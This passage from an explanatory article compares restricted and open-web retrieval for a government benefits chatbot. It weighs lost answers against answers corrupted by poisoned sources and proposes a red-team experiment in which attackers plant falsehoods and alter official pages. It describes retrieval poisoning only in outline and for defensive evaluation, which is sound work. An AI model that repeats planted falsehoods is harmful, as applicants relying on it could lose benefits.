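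The open web can also contain the only correction to a false story. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about false stories for which the only rebuttal was in Turkish, and a chatbot found and translated it. An approved list of English-language outlets would have excluded that rebuttal. None of these audits ran the same chatbot with and without such a list, so there is no direct measurement of how restriction would affect answers about news.

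### When a system says it doesn't know

Restricted systems will probably decline more questions, and NewsGuard's audits offer a rough comparison. The chatbots it tested declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never declined a year later, after most had added web search.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
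| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two. The Decoder also reported that the chatbots debunked more claims. When the chatbots stopped abstaining, good answers rose by 14 percentage points and false ones by 17. The companies changed their models in other ways that year, so web search can't explain the whole change. But anyone who thinks a false answer does more harm than a good one does good would have preferred the 2024 chatbots, which abstained more often.

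Abstention protects people only if they can recognise it. Lexis+ AI returned a list of states for each question, and Afane and colleagues counted any state missing from the list as a "no". A lawyer would probably do the same. But the tool found only 29% of the laws in the answer key, so many states were missing only because it hadn't found their laws.

If an applicant asked about an exemption that the agency's pages didn't mention, the benefits assistant could make the same mistake and falsely answer, "There is no exemption." An accurate answer would be "The agency's pages don't mention one, but a caseworker can check," which also tells the applicant what to do next.

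Questions with a false premise are particularly difficult, such as when an applicant asks why the agency abolished an exemption that still exists. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates for such questions in a set of 142 that legal experts wrote by hand. To correct the premise, the assistant needs a page showing that the exemption still exists. The agency may never have published one because it had no reason to deny a rumour. Such a page is more likely to exist on the open web.

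### When restriction is worth it

An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh lost answers against poisoned ones. Suppose the agency's assistant receives 10,000 questions, and assume for now that it makes no ordinary mistakes.

| Outcome | Open system | Restricted system |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Poisoned answer | 50 | 5 |
| No answer | 450 | 1,995 |

Restriction prevents 45 poisoned answers and costs 1,500 good ones. Let H be the harm from one poisoned answer and B the benefit of one good answer. Restriction is worthwhile if

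45 × H > 1,500 × B

which means that H must be more than about 33 times B.

Restricting the assistant to official pages probably isn't worthwhile for a question about office hours, where a wrong answer means a wasted trip for the applicant and a right one saves her a phone call. It could easily be worthwhile for the income limit, since an applicant who is given a limit that is too low could miss out on a year of benefits. The agency could therefore restrict the assistant to official pages for limits and deadlines but let it read more widely about everything else.

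The threshold of 33 is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | H must exceed B by a factor of |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Attacks are a tenth as common, so the open system gives 5 poisoned answers and the restricted one 0.5 | 333 |
| Staff answer 1,000 of the 1,500 lost questions | 11 |
| Restriction also prevents 100 ordinary errors that do as much harm | 10 |

Attack frequency matters most here and is the hardest number to find. If almost nobody is trying to poison answers about benefits, restriction is worthwhile only if it reduces ordinary errors, as it did in the neurology test. The cheapest improvement may be a good way to transfer users from the assistant to a person, although the calculation leaves out the cost of staff time.

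The average also doesn't show how unevenly the losses would be distributed. Official pages cover common situations best, so the people who lose the 1,500 answers would mostly be those with unusual circumstances. They may have nowhere else to ask, and a good answer could be worth far more than B to them.

### A test of all four designs

Nobody seems to have measured lost answers and poisoned answers in the same system. The neurology test had no attackers, and the attack experiments described earlier mostly used questions that the collection could answer. Security is a small part of RAG research. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) classified only about 4% of 128 highly cited studies as mainly about security or vulnerabilities.

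A useful experiment would test all four designs with the same model and the same 10,000 questions from real applicants, including questions that the agency's pages can't answer. Caseworkers would write the correct answers from the law itself, so that gaps and outdated figures on the approved pages would count as errors. The test would run through January, when the limits change, and include long conversations as well as single questions. Some tasks would involve actions, such as updating an applicant's bank details, because the experiment couldn't otherwise measure the benefit of limiting actions.

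For each question, the researchers would record whether the collection contained the right passage, whether that passage reached the context, and whether the answer used it correctly. This would let them distinguish between missing coverage, retrieval errors and reading errors. They would also count how often the assistant declined to answer and how often the applicant then got the answer from staff.

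Attackers would know every design and have equal time to work on each, but they wouldn't see the test questions. This is closer to real life than most current tests. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack papers target questions the attacker can't know in advance or whatever private records turn up, compared with 2 of 56 defence papers and 1 of 15 evaluation papers. A separate group with valid accounts would alter official pages.

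The test would have to be large. At the rates in the invented example, 1,000 questions would produce about five poisoned answers in the open system and perhaps one or none in the restricted system, too few to compare reliably. Even 10,000 questions might not be enough if all 50 poisoned answers came from one page, so the attackers would need to plant many falsehoods on different subjects.
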